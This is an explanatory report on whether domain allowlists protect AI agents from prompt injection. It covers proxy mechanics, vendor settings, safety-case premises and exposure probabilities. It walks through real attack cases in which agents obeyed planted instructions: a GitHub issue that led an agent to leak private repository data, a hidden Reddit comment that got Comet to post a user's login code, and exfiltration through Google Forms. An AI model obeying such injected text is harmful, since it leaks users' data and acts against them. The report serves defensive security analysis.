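# Restricting AI agents to approved sources: what allowlists can and cannot guarantee

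## Agents, prompt injection and approved-source lists

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for its user, for example by opening web pages, running commands, editing files or sending messages. It chooses each step based on the text it reads, including text written by strangers, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. One common response is an allowlist, which permits listed sources or destinations and blocks all others. A company might restrict a coding agent to the company's own repositories and a few documentation sites, and then argue that attackers can no longer reach the agent with hostile text.

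An approved-source list is appealing partly because it does not rely on the model's judgement, so a blocked site stays blocked however cleverly someone words the page. But the argument that a list prevents prompt injection depends on two claims: that the agent can reach only approved sites, and that nobody who writes on those sites will plant malicious instructions. An engineer can check the first, but the second is much harder to check.

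### Why an agent may obey a page

An agent runs in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model its standing instructions and the user's task as text, and the model writes a reply. When the reply includes a tool call, such as a request to fetch a page, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After an hour, most of the text may have come from web pages, files and command output, with the user's short request near the top.

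*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes how a model receives system instructions, user requests, retrieved pages and its own reasoning as a single continuous stream of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Developers insert role tags to mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool. The tags are meant to defend against injection, because a model that recognises a web page as tool output should treat it as data and ignore any commands in it. But models learn to respect the tags, and this learned behaviour can fail. Injected text succeeds when it takes on the authority of a higher role, for instance by imitating a message from the user. When a model does obey a page, its output alone does not show whether it mistook the text for the user's or recognised it correctly and obeyed anyway.

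In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions in pages, which makes attacks less likely to work, but models do not behave the same way every time and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Willison is therefore scornful of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

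Prompt injection remains unsolved despite considerable effort. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists training, automated monitors and thousands of hours of attack testing among the company's defences, but still calls robustness a "hard, open problem". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security non-profit. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. That is less reassuring now, as Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

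### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's main concern is the theft of private data, which an agent is vulnerable to when it meets three conditions at once. It has access to private data. It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning that text or images controlled by an attacker could reach the model. And it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data somewhere the attacker can read it (exfiltration). An email assistant can meet all three conditions because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail.

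Approved-source lists come in two kinds, each meant to remove a different condition. A reading restriction limits the sources an agent may take content from, and is meant to keep out untrusted content. A sending restriction limits where the agent's requests and data may go, and is meant to stop data from leaving. Neither removes the agent's access to private data, so an organisation has to withhold that data separately. Some products help with this. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, makes stored secrets available during workspace setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

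The record so far favours restricting where agents can send data. Willison lists successful attacks on well over a dozen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took. After such a fix, the model is as open to injection as before, but the attacker has no way to receive the data.

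Theft is only one of the harms. OpenAI gives the example of an apartment listing with planted text that gets an agent to recommend it whatever the user asked for. A sending restriction would not stop this, because no private data leaves. A reading restriction would prevent both this harm and theft if it kept attackers' text out. That is a broader guarantee, so it requires more proof.

### One list, two jobs

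In practice a single list of domains often serves as both kinds of restriction, because blocking a domain stops traffic in both directions. A web request carries data out, in the address and sometimes in an attached body, and the response brings text back. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) presents one firewall as helping against both prompt injection and data exfiltration. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide similarly listed protection from data theft and from malicious downloads as benefits of the same domain controls.

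A single allowlist can restrict both where an agent sends data and what it reads, and this works for domains that are off the list. But approving a domain for sending should depend on who can read the data that arrives there, while approving it for reading should depend on who can write the content that appears there. A newspaper's website, for example, may be of little use to an attacker for collecting stolen data, yet still carry comments from anyone with an email address.

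An allowlist can stop an agent from sending data to an attacker even when it does not stop the agent from reading the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of prompt injection in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. The report contains hidden instructions, and Codex follows them and sends details of the latest code change to an attacker's server. If the administrator had turned on OpenAI's preset allowlist for software development, Codex would still have read the instructions, because GitHub is on the list, but the leak would have failed because the attacker's server is not.

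An allowlist can help prevent data theft only if the attacker needs an outside server. Willison describes an attack on a GitHub connector that let agents read public issues, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes. Those three abilities were enough for theft, and all of them were on GitHub, so an allowlist containing only GitHub would not have blocked any of them.

OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff run Codex, sets separate rules for web search and network traffic. Web search may use only a stored index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent does not fetch live pages through it. The network policy allows requests to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The stored index reduces exposure to newly posted content, but its pages are still written by the same people, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

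### How a request passes or fails

A proxy, a program that the agent's outgoing network requests pass through, usually applies the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fairly typical one. It comes with an optional sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox on the same machine, and sandboxed commands have no direct access to the network. On Linux they run in a compartment with no outside connection, and on macOS the system by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

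When a command tries to download a package, it requests a connection to a named host through the proxy. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy compares that hostname with the allowed and denied domains. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP address and connects, unless the name resolves only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses. If the host is not on the allowlist, the command normally waits for someone to approve or reject the connection, but under a stricter setting the proxy blocks it immediately.

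The proxy checks only the hostname against the approved list. By default it does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot detect which page on a site the agent opened, what the page contained or what the request carried. A program can also sometimes disguise its real destination. When a request passes, it means only that the request named an approved host, and the text that comes back has not been checked.

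The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In the firewall for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, an entry for a domain covers that domain and all its subdomains. In Codex's local proxy, a plain entry covers one exact host, and subdomains need a wildcard. An administrator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot therefore also allows every subdomain of the plain entries. Copilot's firewall also accepts full web addresses, which limit the agent to one folder on a host and everything below it. This precision is useful for restricting what an agent reads, because one project's folder usually has far fewer authors than the whole site.

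### What current products offer

Vendors set different defaults for agents' network access. Cursor gives its cloud coding agents internet access by default, with optional domain limits, according to its *Secrets & Network* documentation. Codex starts with network access off. Anthropic's default for Claude Code's cloud sessions is in between, with limited access and a long built-in allowlist.

| Vendor | Product | Starting point | Main choices |
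|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex, cloud | Internet off once setup has finished | Stay off; start from an empty list; use the preset development list; allow all domains. Can also block the request types meant for uploading or changing data |
| OpenAI | Codex, local | Network off for commands; web search uses the stored index | Turn the network on, with or without a proxy that applies domain rules |
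| Anthropic | Claude Code, local | Sandbox off; when on, the domain list starts empty | Approve hosts when asked, list them in advance, or refuse all others |
| Anthropic | Claude Code, cloud | Limited access, with package sites and other built-in domains allowed | No access, limited access with a custom list, or full access |
| GitHub | Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, recommended list on | Add domains or addresses; switch off the recommended list or the whole firewall |
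| Cursor | Cloud agents | Internet on | Restrict domains for users, teams or saved environments |

Setting an agent's internet access to "off" does not keep out all outside content. Codex's cloud setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent takes over, and what they download stays in the workspace. OpenAI names the README file of a dependency (outside software that a project downloads and builds on) as a possible carrier of injected instructions, and an agent with no network connection can still read that file. Settings can also mislead on a local machine. If a user turns on Codex's network access without its proxy, commands get unrestricted access and no domain rules apply.

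The built-in lists deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI's preset has about seventy domains, including GitHub, GitLab, SourceForge and the main public package registries, and OpenAI describes them as popular domains that development often requires. GitHub says its recommended list is meant to let the agent download dependencies. OpenAI advises users to point Codex only to "trusted resources". Popularity and usefulness are sensible reasons to include a domain, but they are unrelated to who can publish on it, so a domain's place on the preset is not evidence that outsiders can't write there.

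It also matters who can add to the list. By default, administrators of individual repositories can add their own entries to Copilot's firewall, and an organisation's owners must turn this off if they want one fixed list. In Claude Code, the ordinary sandbox list is more like a list of hosts that commands can reach without asking, because a user can approve a new host during a session. If the user chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that also covers its page-fetching tool, so a developer who only meant to let a command download something has also allowed the agent to read pages from that site. However, the sandbox's own list of allowed domains does not limit the page-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules.

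Most of these lists cover only part of what an agent does. GitHub's firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to setup steps or external tool servers. GitHub warns that the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to GitHub and to connected outside services bypasses the list. The details also change quickly. The setting that makes Claude Code's local sandbox refuse unlisted hosts without asking requires version 2.1.219 or later, so anyone who relies on it has to record which version is running.

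### Where the trusted-content assumption enters

An organisation that wants to rely on such a list may have to defend it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers attack a safety case by looking for defeaters, specific reasons why a step in the argument might be false. Reduced to its bones, the argument for a reading restriction goes:

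1. The agent takes in content only from sources on the list.
2. Content from those sources contains no attacker's instructions.
3. Therefore no attacker's instructions reach the agent.

Configuration files, proxy logs and tests can support the claim that the agent reads only from the list, but they are not evidence that the approved content is clean. That second premise, the trusted-content assumption, often goes unwritten because the word "approved" seems to settle it. Each premise can fail while the other holds. A page-fetching tool that bypasses the proxy is a defeater for the claim about the network, whereas a public issue tracker on an approved domain is a defeater for the trusted-content assumption.

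A sending restriction can prevent data theft even after a prompt injection succeeds, as long as the agent can send data only to listed destinations and no attacker can read what arrives there. Both conditions still need defending. Anthropic warns, in its comparison of ways to isolate Claude Code, that any approach that allows outbound traffic can leak data the agent can read. The restriction also doesn't prevent harm other than theft, since an agent that cannot send data to an attacker can still follow instructions in a stranger's bug report to delete a file or write a flaw into its user's code.

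## Writing down what the restriction has to prove

A reviewer can't check the claim that "the agent only reads trusted sources" until someone defines "trusted". It could mean that the company trusts the firm that runs each website, or everyone who can post there. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the agent, its tools and the websites it visits are not malicious and work as intended. The attacker only has to post a review or send an email that the agent later reads. A company could therefore vet the operator of every site on its list and still be open to attack.

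Spelled out, a reading restriction keeps attackers' instructions away from the agent only if four premises hold:

1. The agent reads only from sources on the list.
2. The company knows who can write to each source, directly or through another system.
3. None of those writers is hostile, careless or compromised.
4. All of this stays true for as long as the company relies on it.

A careless writer might paste a stranger's message into a wiki page without reading it closely. A compromised writer is an honest person whose account an attacker controls.

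A sending restriction needs two premises to prevent data theft:

1. The agent's data goes only to destinations on the list.
2. No attacker can read it there.

These premises also have to stay true over time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a reason to write down both the reading and the sending premises. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If true, the reading premises would remove the source, and the sending premises would remove one sink, the transfer of data to an outsider.

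### An example deployment and its writers

Suppose a software company has a coding agent that fixes bugs. The agent picks up a ticket, looks up background in the company's documents, changes the code and installs any packages the code needs. Its allowlist has five entries: an internal wiki (Confluence), an issue tracker (Jira Service Management), github.com, the npm registry (the main public source of JavaScript packages) and npm's documentation site. Atlassian makes both Confluence and Jira Service Management.

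Outsiders may be able to write to all five entries on this list, even though it looks cautious. Two of the entries are the company's own systems, and github.com and npm are on OpenAI's preset list for development.

The wiki is the most closed of them, but companies can invite contractors and other outsiders as guests. Atlassian's *What can guests see and do in Confluence?* says that a guest can by default add pages, comments and attachments in one assigned space. The tracker is more exposed. Atlassian's *How customers create requests by email* describes how a customer's email becomes a work item and their reply to a notification becomes a comment on it. Administrators can also open the customer portal to public sign-up, although Atlassian's *Managing access to your service project* warns that they then have no control over who creates an account and raises requests.

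Anyone can publish on GitHub or the registry. For the registry, the main requirement in npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages* is to sign up for an account. The documentation site's operator controls what appears there, but one of its pages, npm's *About public packages*, has a link for editing the page on GitHub. A stranger can use such a link to propose new text, which the site's maintainers accept or reject.

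| Source | Who can put text there | How an outsider could do it | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | Employees and invited guests | Add a page, comment or attachment as a guest | The list of guests and the spaces they can edit |
| Issue tracker | Employees and customers; with open sign-up, anyone | Send an email or fill in the portal's form | Sign-up and email settings, but not who is behind an address |
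| github.com: the company's repositories | Collaborators; on public repositories, also any account holder | Open an issue, comment or propose a code change | The collaborator list and the limits on issues and comments |
| github.com: all other public repositories | Anyone with an account | Create a repository | Individual repositories, but not the whole site |
| Package registry | Anyone with an account | Publish a package | The publishers of packages it already uses, but not of the whole registry |
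| Documentation site | The site's maintainers | Propose an edit that a maintainer accepts | The public history of edits |

GitHub takes up two rows because one entry on the allowlist covers both the company's own repositories, where the company chooses the collaborators, and all other repositories, where it has no say over who writes.

### Evidence for each premise

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in safety cases into seven families, including experiments, formal proofs, expert judgement and data from systems in use. These families are useful because a lot of one kind of evidence cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, running more network tests would not show who has an account on the wiki.

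To support the claim that the agent reads only from the list, the configuration files, proxy logs and tests have to cover every tool the agent has and the list that the software actually applies. That list may be longer than the one an administrator typed. For instance, GitHub always lets its Copilot agent reach hosts that it uses to interact with GitHub.

Evidence about who can write to a source comes from permission settings, guest lists, sign-up rules, and an inventory of every system that copies text into another. An administrator could collect most of this for the wiki in an afternoon, since Confluence shows who all the guests are. Collecting it for all of github.com is impossible, so the company has to narrow that entry to particular repositories or admit that it doesn't know who the writers are.

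It is even harder to show that no writer is hostile, careless or compromised. For a few dozen employees, the company could point to background checks, two-step login and a rule that a colleague reviews each wiki page before the agent may read it, but it has nothing comparable for strangers. Even for employees, these measures make an attack less likely without proving that nobody will attempt one.

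Scanning text for attacks doesn't remove the need to consider who could have written it. OpenAI doubts filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious, because well-developed attacks usually get past them. Recognising such an attack is much like recognising a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. Outside researchers reported one example to the company, an email that read like a routine follow-up about staffing. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time. Content can also be malicious when the tool that fetches it is reliable. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which tests attacks on agents during long tasks, treats content as possibly attacker-influenced even when a trusted file or web tool returns it, since the attacker may have changed the record beforehand.

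Even good evidence about who can write to a source goes out of date, sometimes without the company changing anything. GitHub's *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced on 29 June that a repository's administrators could limit the opening of issues to people with write access. Five weeks later, GitHub's *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions* (2026) announced that people with the triage role, who help sort issues but cannot change the code, could also open issues under that setting. A safety case written in July might have stated that only people with write access could open issues, which was false by 4 August. The added risk is small, because the company decides who gets the triage role, but the reviewer would be relying on an outdated claim.

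Some protections expire by design. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes limits, lasting between 24 hours and six months, on who can comment or open issues. When a limit expires, everyone can write again. Evidence that the premises will last therefore has to include a date for each check, a person responsible for repeating it, and a list of events that should trigger a new one, such as a change to a vendor's permissions.

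For outgoing data, the same proxy logs and tests can show that it goes only to listed destinations. Whether an attacker can read it there depends on who can see what arrives, and the example deployment offers little protection on this point. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a security vendor's guide, points out that an agent following injected instructions could upload private data to a public GitHub repository or publish it in an npm package. The issue tracker may also leak data, because Atlassian says it emails staff comments to the customer who raised the request. If the coding agent's comments are emailed too, an attacker could plant instructions in a support request and receive the stolen data in the reply.

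If the company enforces it, a domain list establishes only that the agent reads from no unlisted sources and that its data goes to no unlisted destinations. The company needs other evidence to establish who can write to the listed sources, who can read the data at the listed destinations, and whether either changes over time.

### How confident a reviewer can be

The reading premises must all be true, so small doubts about each one add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI model would help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, and 95% confidence in its overall claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

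The example deployment needs more claims than that, sixteen in total. One is about the network, and the other fifteen are three for each of the five sources: who writes there, whether any of those people is a danger, and whether both answers will stay true. If the claims are independent and all of them must be true, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.7% confidence in each.

These figures shouldn't be taken too literally. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, and they note that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better. The precise numbers hardly matter here, though, because nobody could be 99.7% confident that github.com has no hostile writers. Millions of strangers can post there, so the sensible estimate is close to zero, and the argument fails.

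### Meeting hostile text by chance

The company might instead make the weaker, probabilistic claim that hostile text is rare and the allowlist makes it rarer.

Let p be the share of items that contain hostile instructions and n the number of items the agent reads in a year. An item here is any separate piece of text, such as a web page, a ticket or a file. If each item is an independent random draw, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of reading at least one hostile item is therefore:

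1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the agent reads 50,000 items a year, about 200 each working day, and 1 item in 100,000 is hostile. Both numbers are invented, although *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar rate on the public web, roughly 0.8 pages in 100,000. The chance that the agent reads at least one hostile item in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%. If an approved-source list cuts the rate tenfold, to 1 in a million, the chance falls to about 5%.

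That is a real improvement, but it depends on how much the agents read. When p is small, the chance of meeting hostile text depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of hostile items, which the list has reduced from 0.5 to 0.05. If the company sets up ten such agents, they read 500,000 items a year between them, and the chance that at least one meets hostile text is back to 39%. A single agent running for five years has a 22% chance. To get one agent's yearly risk down to 1%, the list would have to cut the original rate of hostile items about fiftyfold.

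All of these are chances that an agent will read hostile text, not that the company will be harmed, since the agent may well ignore the text. They are useful for comparing two lists or deciding how many agents to run, as long as no attacker is targeting the company.

### When the attacker chooses where to write

Suppose the five approved sources contain a million items and only one is hostile, a bug report that an attacker has emailed to the issue tracker. The agent's job is to read every new bug report, so the chance that it reads the hostile one is close to 100%. The formula again gives about 5% for a year's reading, because the rate is 1 in a million. Adding another million harmless pages to the company's wiki would halve that rate without changing the agent's chance of reading the bug report.

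The formula fails because the items are no longer independent draws. The attacker has put the text where the agent was going to look.

A hostile document can still reach an agent that searches a large collection and reads only the best matches. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using eleven document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 search queries, added one hostile document per query, and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Hostile documents that were not tailored to the query never appeared. Tailored ones appeared nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the two hardest.

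The size of the collection made no observable difference. One collection has 5.4 million documents, so if the five results were random draws, a given document would appear about once in a million searches. The formula may overstate the danger from stray text, but it understates the danger from tailored text by a factor of nearly a million. The attacker does have to anticipate what the user will ask, and the attack often worked less well when the attacker had prepared the text for a different search model. But an attacker who knows that the agent fixes bugs in a certain product can make a fair guess at its searches.

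Risk analysts had this argument long before AI agents. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) accept that standard probability models suit earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, but object to using them for people who study the defences and then decide where to strike.

In one example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one plan's target heavily, cutting deaths there by 90%, or protect both targets lightly, cutting deaths at each by 80%. Under a standard analysis, the defender expects plan B and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. In the 40% of cases where it wouldn't, the attacker switches to plan A.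 Protecting both targets now saves an expected 576,000 lives, against 540,000 for protecting only plan B's target. The defender's original probabilities were correct but led to the worse decision because they left out what the attacker could learn.

An attacker can learn a lot about a coding agent from public information. OpenAI publishes its preset list of domains, and a public repository usually shows which packages its code depends on. *Blocking at the Boundary* assumes an attacker who may know or infer the user's task, the agent's likely tools and sources, and the main steps of the work. The assumption is reasonable, since this attacker cannot watch the agent or change the planted text once the task begins. If the company locks down its wiki, the attacker can plant text in the issue tracker instead.

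A reviewer should therefore ask, for each source, how likely an attacker who chose it would be to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of getting text in front of the agent is 1% through the wiki, 2% through the documentation site and 90% through the tracker. Removing the wiki and the documentation site from the list would still leave the attacker with a 90% chance. Brown and Cox give similar advice on spending a defender's budget. Where the attacker's knowledge is uncertain, they recommend choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss across the possibilities, instead of relying on one estimate.

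Claiming that a restriction excludes a determined attacker is much stronger than claiming that it makes accidents rare. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that the field has lacked a single security criterion that can be checked by proof and covers everything a worst-case language model might do, under stated assumptions about the attacker. In its model of a secure agent, a trusted planner fixes the tool calls that the task requires before the agent reads any untrusted content, and a monitor then allows or denies each call. Willison quotes a paper on secure design that similarly requires that it be impossible for untrusted input to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. Both approaches assume that hostile text will reach the agent, so they restrict what that text can do.

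A domain list alone could exclude outside attackers only if they could not write to any approved source. In the example deployment, the company would have to replace github.com with a few repositories that only its staff can write to, drop the public registry, stop the agent from reading customers' tickets, remove guests from the wiki and vet every edit to the documentation. The agent would then be much harder to attack, but it could do much less of its job, and the company would still be trusting every employee with a wiki account.

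## Checking who can write on approved websites

A company that vets a website's operator still learns little about who else writes there. One page of an online shop may contain a seller's description, customers' reviews and a paid advert, all at the same address. The company therefore has to check who can write on each kind of page the agent will read.

### One domain, many writers

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 20 imitation platforms to train a model to detect injected text. They put attacks in messages, emails, posts, comments, README files and product descriptions. On the real platforms, people other than the operator write nearly all of this text, so these six types are a good first list of what to look for on a site.

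The hostile bug report in OpenAI's Codex documentation shows that a domain entry can't separate the maintainers' code from issues posted by strangers. Both are under github.com and the project's name, and the report's address differs only after that, with the word "issues". The github.com entry on OpenAI's preset list therefore allows both. OpenAI also advises users to allow only the request types they need. That would have blocked the upload in its example, but the agent would still have read the report, because reading an issue takes the same kind of request as reading any other page.

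The preset list also includes google.com. Where entries cover subdomains, as in Copilot's firewall, this would also allow docs.google.com, where anyone can publish a document or a form. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a leak from the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from docs.google.com, so an attacker could collect the user's emails through a Google Form on the same host.

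### A GitHub issue and a Reddit comment

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) is the original account of the GitHub connector attack that Willison describes. The attack used GitHub's own MCP server (MCP is a common protocol for linking agents to outside tools). The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They opened an issue containing instructions for the agent on the public repository, as any account holder could, and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

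Nobody had tampered with the tools, and GitHub worked as designed. The user owned the repository that carried the attack, and the mistake was to treat the owner as its only writer. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users switch to approving everything automatically.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve this alone by patching its server, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have kept the private repositories out of reach, although the agent would still have read the hostile issue. GitHub's first partial remedy also addressed the leak without stopping the agent from reading hostile issues. In August, GitHub (2025) started checking the connector's traffic with public repositories for exposed secrets such as access tokens. This check would probably have missed the salary leaked in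 the demonstration, since a salary is not that kind of secret.

On 10 December, GitHub (2025) announced changes that restrict what an agent can read. The connector now strips invisible characters and other hidden text by default, and administrators can enable tools individually, for example to let the agent read files but not issues. In public repositories, an optional "lockdown mode" shows the agent only content from people with push access, meaning those who can change the code. This mode would have hidden Invariant Labs' issue from the agent, provided that the attacker had no push access.

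Lockdown mode doesn't suit agents whose job is to read what strangers write. GitHub says a project may need to turn it off for jobs such as sorting new issues and detecting spam. The filter can also fail. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-48529* (25 June 2026) describes a flaw in which a server shared by several people checked everyone's permissions with the first user's credentials. According to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*, the server could then wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model.

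In the other well-documented case, described in *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In their demonstration, a user asks Comet to summarise a Reddit post. One comment on the post contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, and Comet gives the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. Comet then follows the hidden instructions. It uses the user's logged-in accounts to obtain an email address and a one-time login code, and posts both in a reply to the comment, which could let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

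The attack used only Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity's own site, all reputable sites that a cautious administrator might have approved. The history of the fix also shows that a flaw a vendor describes as "patched" may not be fully fixed. Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, Perplexity issued a fix two days later, and a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed to be closed. After publishing the details on 20 August, the researchers found in another test that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported another flaw in Comet, this time with the instructions in an image.

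### How often web pages carry injections

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers. They show that an attack is possible, but not how often an agent would meet one. The best evidence on frequency comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half were harmless, for instance because the page was a tutorial on prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

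The researchers then worked out who had put each one there:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job posts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Contributors and users were responsible for injections on 106 of the 285 hosts, or 37%. Counting injections rather than hosts inflates the operators' share, because an operator can add the same line to every page of a site. The 81 hosts with injections from users had fewer than three each on average, which is roughly what one would expect if individuals were leaving them here and there.

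Many of the injections also look like attempts by site owners to fight scrapers. These are a nuisance for a company's agent but much less serious than theft. The team found another 3,300 or so injections through two search services for internet-connected machines, then sorted the whole collection by purpose. The largest group tried to make the model produce garbage. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's instructions.

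An operator's injections are also fairly easy to check for. Over half of those in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. A reviewer can inspect the headers and source of a few pages before approving the site, and a page-fetching tool that passes on only the visible text will drop the headers anyway. But a reviewer can't learn much about future comments by inspecting the existing ones.

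Khodayari and colleagues also found that injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular domains, and that the rate rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Job listing, shopping, web hosting and phone service sites had raised rates even when they were popular. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates. The job and shopping sites are a predictable exception, because they publish text from people who stand to gain if an AI system ranks them first.

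To test whether the injections worked, the team took 100 pages, each containing a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total. Small models reading plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. The other groups of models complied in about 2% to 3% of plain-text trials, and the rate across all trials was below 2%. Models complied less often when the pages kept their HTML markup, probably because the markup showed that the text was hidden. But the long HTML pages also made the models fail outright in about a fifth of trials, so the lower rate somewhat overstates how well they resisted the injections.

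The rate could be higher than 8% for a working agent. The trials tested whether a summary changed, and the models had no tools to misuse. The injections were also crude, with 54 reused templates accounting for 95% of the collection. An attacker who tailored an injection to one particular agent could expect to succeed more often.

### What this says for a list of popular sites

A company that limits its agent to well-known sites can fairly claim that the agent is less likely to come across an injection by accident. The popularity figures support this claim as long as the list leaves out the kinds of site where injection rates stay high, but they don't show that popular sites are free of attackers.

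Common Crawl mostly contains pages that anyone can open without logging in, so the count largely misses social media feeds, customer portals and other places where agents do personal work. A search for known phrases also cannot find new wording, and it will usually miss injections in other languages. A site could show the injection only to AI agents and serve the crawler a clean page. The rate is probably rising. Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although it judged most of them unsophisticated.

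A public crawl could miss many of the injections people write when money or a job is at stake. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, which make up most of what a recruiter's agent reads. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages.

Their own study is a census of GitHub, which most coding agents' allowlists include. They searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but sends to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. By the formula for chance exposure, an agent that read 50,000 of these items at random in a year would have about a 1.5% chance of encountering an attack.

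But the attackers targeted particular projects and agents. Nineteen of the 43 hidden instructions were on projects belonging to six prominent technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's published workflow files. Four were on a single project, Google's Gemini CLI, between March and August 2026. An agent that read every new issue there would have encountered all four in under six months, regardless of the average rate across GitHub. These counts are too low because the census left out instructions written in plain sight.

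Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model called GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight of the 43. This is reassuring about the stronger models, but small, fast models are the natural choice for a job like sorting every new issue. The test also covered only each model's first response. An attack can also do some harm without being obeyed. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 trials, so it didn't do the legitimate task in those trials.

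Attackers who aim at one agent need very little access. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 working attacks on four test web applications, even though it assumes that attackers can do only what an ordinary user can on the target site, such as posting comments, filling in forms or sending messages. Attacks like these would barely add to a count of injections across the whole web, because each may need only one comment on one page.

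### Finding out what the agent reads

Whoever checks a site should first go through a week or two of the agent's tool records and list the kinds of page it actually opened for its task. The proxy's log may not be enough, as it may show only hostnames. A coding agent might need reference pages from npm's documentation and some files from GitHub, but not the forums, profiles or discussions on either.

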